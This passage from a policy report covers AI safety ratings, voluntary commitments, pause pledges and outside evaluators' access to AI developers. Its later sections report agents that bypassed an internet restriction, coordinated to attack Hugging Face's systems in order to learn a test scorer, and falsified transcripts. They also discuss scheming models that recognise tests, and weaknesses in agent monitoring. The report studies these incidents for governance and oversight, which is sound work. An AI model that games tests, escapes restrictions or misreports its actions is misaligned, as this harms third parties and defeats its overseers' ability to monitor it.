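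The effects of ratings and law are hardest to separate for safety frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs before the December 2025 edition, and by mid-2026 both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had issued fuller versions. The institute itself connects these updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the US and the EU. Developers had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such frameworks, so they were under at least three pressures to produce them.

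Companies that were graded without the same legal pressure can help separate the effect of the grades from that of the law. The five companies with frameworks all belong to American groups. In December 2025 the institute advised three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, to publish frameworks, but none had done so by June 2026. This suggests that the grades alone were not enough, though Chinese regulators also expect different things from companies. Mistral complicates the legal explanation, because it is based in the EU and had no framework either.

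The advice that the institute gave in December 2025 offers another check, since it repeated much of it seven months later.

| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Situation in the July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Complete the survey | Completed |
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative risk thresholds with measurable ones | Same advice again |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | Same advice again |
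| Google DeepMind | Clarify how its internal governance bodies relate and act | Unclear which body can halt a deployment without the executives |
| xAI | Define what happens when tests reveal a risk | No procedure links a crossed threshold to deployment decisions |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy | Neither published |

Filling in a survey takes a company some staff time, but setting a measurable threshold could one day oblige it to hold back a product. Companies have not taken that kind of advice, and the four highest-rated developers weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

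Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged its framework the most detailed. A company's grade can thus improve even when it loosens the commitment most relevant to a release.

### Three years of the transparency index

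The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run longer than the AI Safety Index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. Each edition has 100 indicators, so a company's score is out of 100.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team searched public material |
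| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team researched the other six |

The rise in 2024 is the strongest evidence that a rating body can get companies to disclose information. The team asked developers to write reports for the index, which could include information not yet public. On average, companies revealed something new on 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new disclosures. Several developers disclosed for the first time the computing power and hardware they had used in training. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concluded that the index "in tandem with other interventions" was driving improvement, which leaves open how much the other interventions contributed.

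The average transparency score rose partly because of who took part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) states that 14 of the 19 developers contacted provided reports, and companies that declined were not included in the average. Some of the new information was also easy to give, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create its training data.

In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, adding more on how developers acquire data and how people use their models. It also scored companies that had not submitted a report, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were new to the index. Both changes probably lowered the average, so the drop from 58 to 40.7 does not mean that the typical developer withdrew a third of what it had published.

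But new entrants do not account for the whole fall, because companies scored in earlier editions also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the most transparent to the least by 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Some reversals also could not have come from a change of method. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was far higher than in 2023.

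Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the table. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. IBM's 95 shows that a high score was achievable. If they are right, a rating can push a company to avoid the bottom but loses its influence after that. Even a very low score may not move a company, since xAI and Midjourney seemed willing to accept 14 points each.

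Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they said more about topics like usage policies. The law may have encouraged them to disclose more, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

### What happened when other industries were graded

The best-known success of public grades is in Los Angeles, where the county introduced letter grades in 1998, based on official hygiene inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Customers moving to cleaner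 restaurants could not fully explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

The health result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. The same test found the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

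The reanalysis disputes the fall in illness but not the rise in inspection scores. This matters for AI because a developer's score could also improve without its models becoming any safer. AI also lacks an outcome as easy to count as hospital admissions to check the scores against.

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) offers better evidence that poor ratings change behaviour. It studied several hundred companies with environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially minded investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so some companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the companies' toxic emissions rather than their promises. Companies that got a poor first rating later improved more than companies that were rated better or not at all. The response was stronger where improvement was cheap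 and where the industry was heavily regulated.

This fits the AI record fairly well. Developers have answered surveys and published policies, which takes little effort, and their frameworks became more detailed as regulation approached. It also suggests that the effects of ratings and law may not be fully separable, because a bad grade worries a company more if it expects a regulator to read it. The comparison is limited because KLD's clients were investors who used its ratings to choose shares, and no similar group is known to use AI safety grades.

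Ratings also lose force when raters disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in how agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in what they covered for 38%, and differences in weighting for 6%. The paper also found signs that an agency's general opinion of a company influenced its scores on specific points.

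When ratings disagree, a company can advertise the one it likes and has little idea which change would satisfy every rater. AI raters agree about some companies, but DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index and was in the same middle group as Anthropic and Google on a transparency index. Some disagreement is legitimate because the two indexes measure different things. The ESG study suggests that agreeing on how to measure each practice would reduce disagreement more than agreeing on weights, which the Future of Life Institute leaves to each reviewer.

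AI ratings meet some of the conditions that helped elsewhere. The grades are simple and comparable, the press reports them, and poorly rated companies can make cheap improvements. In other respects they differ greatly from the grade cards in restaurant windows. Diners see the card before choosing where to eat and can easily go next door, whereas people who open a chatbot see no grade, and a business that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch. Diners are also the ones who would fall ill, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been the AI company's customers.

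The largest difference is who does the grading. Los Angeles used public inspectors who could enter and inspect kitchens and close dangerous restaurants. Posting letter grades in restaurant windows added publicity to powers the county already had, so even the most famous example of grading by publicity does not show the effect of publicity alone.

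## Why are voluntary safety commitments argued to be weak substitutes for law?

AI safety ratings are not backed by inspectors, so a badly graded developer is constrained mostly by its own commitments. Developers have made these commitments jointly to governments and separately in their own safety frameworks. Some frameworks include a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate.

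Critics object that the developer writes a voluntary commitment, interprets it, judges whether it has kept it, and can amend it when it becomes burdensome. Under a law, other people do those jobs, and a company can lobby for an amendment but not pass one. The objection does not depend on companies being insincere.

### One company in every role

A company that writes its own promise can leave the difficult terms vague, and government involvement does not always prevent this. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, but the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release its most powerful model yet without the commitments applying to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) reports that when more companies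 signed that September, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than each signatory's own best.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, shows how the other roles work. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, before going ahead, but they made the "ultimate determination". The officer also ruled on what the policy meant.

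In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of changes that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The company therefore decided both how much its own missed deadline mattered and what the new deadline would be, although the delay was trivial, the longer interval may well be better, and the company deserves credit for disclosing the lapses.

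Anthropic made another change in May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter security standard. It widened the group of insiders whom the standard did not have to stop from stealing a model. The company argued that the few employees capable of such theft did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company was correcting the standard or weakening it to meet its launch schedule.

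Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had also dropped part of a 2023 promise, to define warning-sign tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure makes a careless retreat less likely, but nobody outside the company's governance has to agree to a change.

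### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose two developers each have a model that is ready to sell but needs more work on its safeguards. Each can wait or release now. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

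If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by releasing, and B faces the same choice. So both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers might sincerely promise to wait and still have a reason to break the promise when the time comes.

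A consequence changes the outcome only if the developer expects it to cost more than the 1 it gains.

| Expected cost of releasing | Payoff from releasing if the rival waits (waiting pays 3) | Payoff from releasing if the rival releases (waiting pays 1) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Release |
| Damage to reputation: 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Release |
| Fine of 1.5, detected half the time: 0.75 | 3.25 | 1.25 | Release |
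| Both of these: 1.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 | Wait |

The fine of 1.5 is too small to deter the developer, who expects to pay it only half the time. That makes the expected fine 0.75, which is less than the 1 gained by violating the rule. To deter violations, the fine would have to exceed 2 at that rate of detection, or the regulator would have to catch more than two thirds of violations at the existing fine. A law may therefore be as weak as a voluntary commitment if nobody can check compliance.

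The last row suggests how ratings and law could work together. Neither the bad grade nor the fine would deter an unsafe release alone, but together they would. This assumes that every unsafe release gets a bad grade. If the public learns about the release only when the regulator detects it, the expected damage to reputation falls to 0.25. The total is then 1, and the developer has no reason to prefer either choice.

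Real developers also face this choice more than once. Suppose each can see what the other did, and would respond to a release by releasing in every later round. A developer that breaks its promise then gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round, so it is better off waiting if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. Promises could help start this kind of cooperation. But it requires rivals who can check on each other, and it breaks down if one release could win a permanent lead.

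National law has a similar weakness. If only one of the two developers faces an expected penalty above 1, it waits and gets a payoff of 1, while its rival abroad releases and gets 4.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others go ahead. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

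| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans whatever others do, and to recommend stronger measures for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures. If those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of models at least as capable until security is adequate | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
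| Protecting the most capable models from theft by states | A requirement | A recommendation for the industry |
| Reporting | Publish key material from evaluations, with sensitive details removed | Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic's earlier safety commitments were already weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version of the policy restricted this exception to an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, and that the starting point changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it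 could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had already come out.
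- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the US federal level.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The first reason would apply to a regulator too, because a statute cannot make an inconclusive test conclusive. But a law can set who decides when the evidence is unclear, and who has to prove what. The old policy included a cautious rule of this kind. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as if the model had crossed it. Williams and Freund note that declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

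Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's new policy but became more positive. They think dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception. They also stress that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought it more honest to break commitments officially than silently, though he saw the company as basically giving up on hard commitments.

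However, honesty about a promise does not replace what the promise did. Williams and Freund argue that the pledge raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction as a pause. In the payoff example, dropping the pledge is like lowering the reputational cost, which was already too small.

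Anthropic and its critics have similar views of the remedy. In version 3.0, the company says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month Anthropic strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached that threshold if it could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons far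 more destructive than COVID-19. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the model has to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Because one condition became stricter and the other looser, most readers could not tell whether the threshold had become harder to reach overall, and Anthropic decides when a model has reached it.

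### Pause pledges at other companies

Anthropic was one of several companies with a pause pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All 12 described how the company could update its policy.

Some of the conditions were strongly worded. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI said it would not deploy models with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks, and that models with "Critical" capabilities needed safeguards even during development.

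By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. It advised Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. That power weakens any pledge, however strict its wording, because it gives the final say to the people under the most commercial pressure. Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments. The order of events fits that warning but does not prove that one company's retreat caused another's.

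The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But each wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the US and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Refusing to go first is rational given the payoffs above, but it means that an offer to pause has no effect until somebody builds a way to verify that the others have stopped.

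### Did companies keep their promises to governments?

Wang and colleagues tested the White House commitments by dividing the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' text. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

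The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

Like the document-based ratings, these scores measure what companies disclosed, so actual compliance may be higher or lower. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. The study cannot show whether the commitments caused any of this conduct, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

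Wang and colleagues see the uncertainty about whether companies kept their commitments as a defect in the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. More than a year after most companies signed, researchers who read hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their progress after, for example, six months.

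Even full compliance would have been little evidence that a company would stop a release. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, security, watermarks, public reports and research, but none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company would hold back a model that failed its tests.

The May 2024 Seoul promises to publish safety frameworks were more directly related to release decisions. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Only 12 frameworks had been published by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one, even though this was the easiest part of the commitment to check. Three of the 12, from Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, contained no conditions for halting deployment.

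### What voluntary commitments do well

The same record also includes some evidence in favor of voluntary commitments. Twelve companies have published policies on catastrophic risk, all since September 2023. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. These are Anthropic's own claims, but Williams and Freund also credit its policy with starting the practice of publishing such policies.

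Companies can revise voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can amend laws. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, readers noticed that its threshold for automated AI research could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The company fixed the wording in just over five weeks. A legislature might have needed years to correct the same ambiguity in a law, and in the meantime companies could have chosen whichever reading was easier to comply with. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems.

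Voluntary frameworks have also supplied text for the law. California, New York and the EU now expect frontier developers to have frameworks of the kind that Anthropic pioneered, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. On this view, a voluntary commitment can be a useful early draft of a law even if the company that wrote it later has second thoughts, as long as legislators act before the practice weakens.

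### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for voluntary restraint is that companies stopped work in the second half of 2026 without any known order to do so.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped another run after an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

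Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These decisions put the companies at a disadvantage, so they count against the simplest version of the payoff example. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within days of the news about GPT-6.1, so OpenAI held back a model while a rival moved ahead. That leaves the question of why the companies made these decisions.

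Incidents are the most likely cause of the pauses, because most pauses followed one closely. OpenAI paused in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic paused after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A developer whose model attacks other companies may lose customers, face lawsuits or damage its own systems, so waiting can become the better choice even if it has made no safety commitment. Developers may not show the same restraint with a model that is profitable to release and would mainly harm other people.

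Legal risk probably contributed to the pauses too, but much of it came from the same incidents, so the two causes are hard to separate. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters on 30 September. If fear of liability contributed to the pauses, they are partly evidence that law can constrain developers.

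The evidence that the promises themselves mattered is mixed. Anthropic paused months after giving up its general duty to do so, so that pledge cannot have been necessary. OpenAI's framework may have had more influence. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, which is close to what its framework required at that level. Incidents alone also do not easily explain the shelving of GPT-6.1, since the reported reason was a test result.

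In each case, the company that paused also decided when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Gray Swan's tracker included a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the work. Its confidence may have been justified, but it did not need anyone else's agreement to resume.

### The White House Accord

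On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

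The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. An auditor could catch a company that misreports its compliance. But a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law, and the other signatories have no legal claim against it. All six signatories are American, so the accord also gives them no assurance about DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral.

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and in early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The government could informally pressure a company that breaks its commitments, for example through contracts, but on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A company deciding whether to delay a profitable model might reasonably expect little punishment for releasing it.

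Signatories have continued to release models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the signing and restricted access to it at first, but this caution came too soon to credit to the accord. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators, which OpenAI pledged to match, also came before the accord. Better evidence of the accord's effect would be a signatory delaying a model because its external auditor objected, when no recent incident had already given it a reason to wait.

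## What would a rating body need to see?

The White House Accord commits its signatories to an outside auditor or evaluator. But companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may examine, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted soon after the signing. How much a rating body needs to see depends on the claim it wants to check. Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but checking whether the company's AI agents kept to their restrictions during internal use requires reading records that only the company holds.

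### A ladder of access

The table lists eight kinds of access, roughly ordered from what companies grant most freely to what they guard most closely. A rating body could skip some of them. For example, it could interview staff without handling a model's weights.

| Access to | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The company has a written rule for halting a release | The company follows the rule |
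| Survey answers | The company states on the record that named outsiders tested a model | The tests were thorough and the company acted on them |
| The public model | The model refuses ordinary requests for help with a cyberattack | The model could not help an attacker who got around its safeguards |
| The model without its safeguards | The model can complete a particular hacking task | Nobody could get more out of it |
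| Weights and internal activations | The model shows no internal sign of treating a test differently from real use | Training never rewarded it for deception |
| Training records and checkpoints | The training runs examined did not reward cheating | Agents built on the model keep to the rules in daily internal use |
| Internal deployment logs | Monitoring caught the known violations in a given period | Managers took the warnings seriously |
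| Staff interviews | Staff who objected to a release got a hearing | The model is technically safe |

In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes as outside testers. It said testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A rating body could ask METR or Apollo to confirm this, but could not tell from OpenAI's answer whether the testers had enough time, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if they had found a serious problem.

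*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors, made an early case that querying a model is not enough either. One reason, according to a summary of the paper by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is that good behaviour is more reassuring when the tester also understands what produced it. That understanding requires access to the weights and to the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while answering.

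Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. If a model breaks into a practice system, it has that ability. If it fails, a tester with better tools or more computing power might still have got it to succeed. Testers can get closer to a model's real abilities by lowering its safeguards, which OpenAI (2026) says some cybersecurity evaluations do, but even then a failed attempt does little to show that the model lacks the ability.

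Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently in use. A tester who can see the activations can look for signs that the model recognises a test. But the weights show only the end result of training, and the tester may still not know what the model learned along the way.

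In *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (2026), Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders examine the training itself. They could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They could inspect the training data, including records of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They could also review what the developer's staff saw going wrong and what they changed in response.

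A rating body would need the record of decisions because corrections that are each sensible can together cause a problem. Suppose staff notice a model writing out plans to cheat and respond by training it on examples with nicer reasoning. If they do this often enough, they may teach the model to hide its plans. A rater who tests only the finished model would see the nicer reasoning but would not know how many corrections produced it.

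A rating body can see how a company uses its models when no launch is imminent by examining its logs and internal systems. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A survey asking whether OpenAI monitors its agents would not have revealed these weaknesses, because OpenAI could truthfully have answered "yes".

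Interviews and internal papers help most when an evaluator can use them to question a company's argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report and a critique by its own staff, and METR followed up in writing and in calls. METR's questions covered how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the access improved the argument for that conclusion.

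### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

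A safety check before public release could not have caught this. OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was one of several research models it began training in May and June and did not intend to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and a test of Sol might have revealed some willingness to cheat. But the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time would not see this behavior.

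Apollo Research makes a more general argument against relying on the final model, based on the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning has become too obscure to read. Early in training, the model may not meet either condition, so checkpoints and training records could reveal reasoning that is no longer visible when the finished model is tested.

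In its article, Apollo estimates that the chance of scheming following this pattern is only slightly above 50%. If scheming never became visible, inspecting the training would not reveal it either. The July incident does not settle the question, because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning and METR could read it in about 1,300 transcripts. But the incident supports Apollo's point that a company's internal records may contain evidence of a danger long before a finished product exists.

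But those records were hard to use. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Three investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The incident helped turn the proposal for embedded evaluators into contracts. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

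Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* report Anthropic's terms. Transluce describes its own terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access.

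| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Apollo: six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and management of risk | Apollo: whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging training runs |
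| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: anything OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce: anything OpenAI declines to approve |
| Choice of interviewees | No approved list reported. Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: OpenAI selects them, and Apollo may suggest names |
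| Redaction | Narrow, defined categories | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Attestation | None reported | Apollo: OpenAI must formally confirm what employees said before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: a report under its own editorial control, with no results on internal-only models. Goodfire: some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
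| Disputes | METR may question redactions in public | Apollo: may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce: may appeal to executives and then to a board committee |

(Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend.)

METR has the broadest remit of the evaluators at Anthropic, which is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic normally withholds details of model architecture, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

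At OpenAI, METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. None of OpenAI's first assessments directly covers how the company decides to release a model. Transluce plans to study that in 2027, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

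### Can OpenAI suppress a bad finding?

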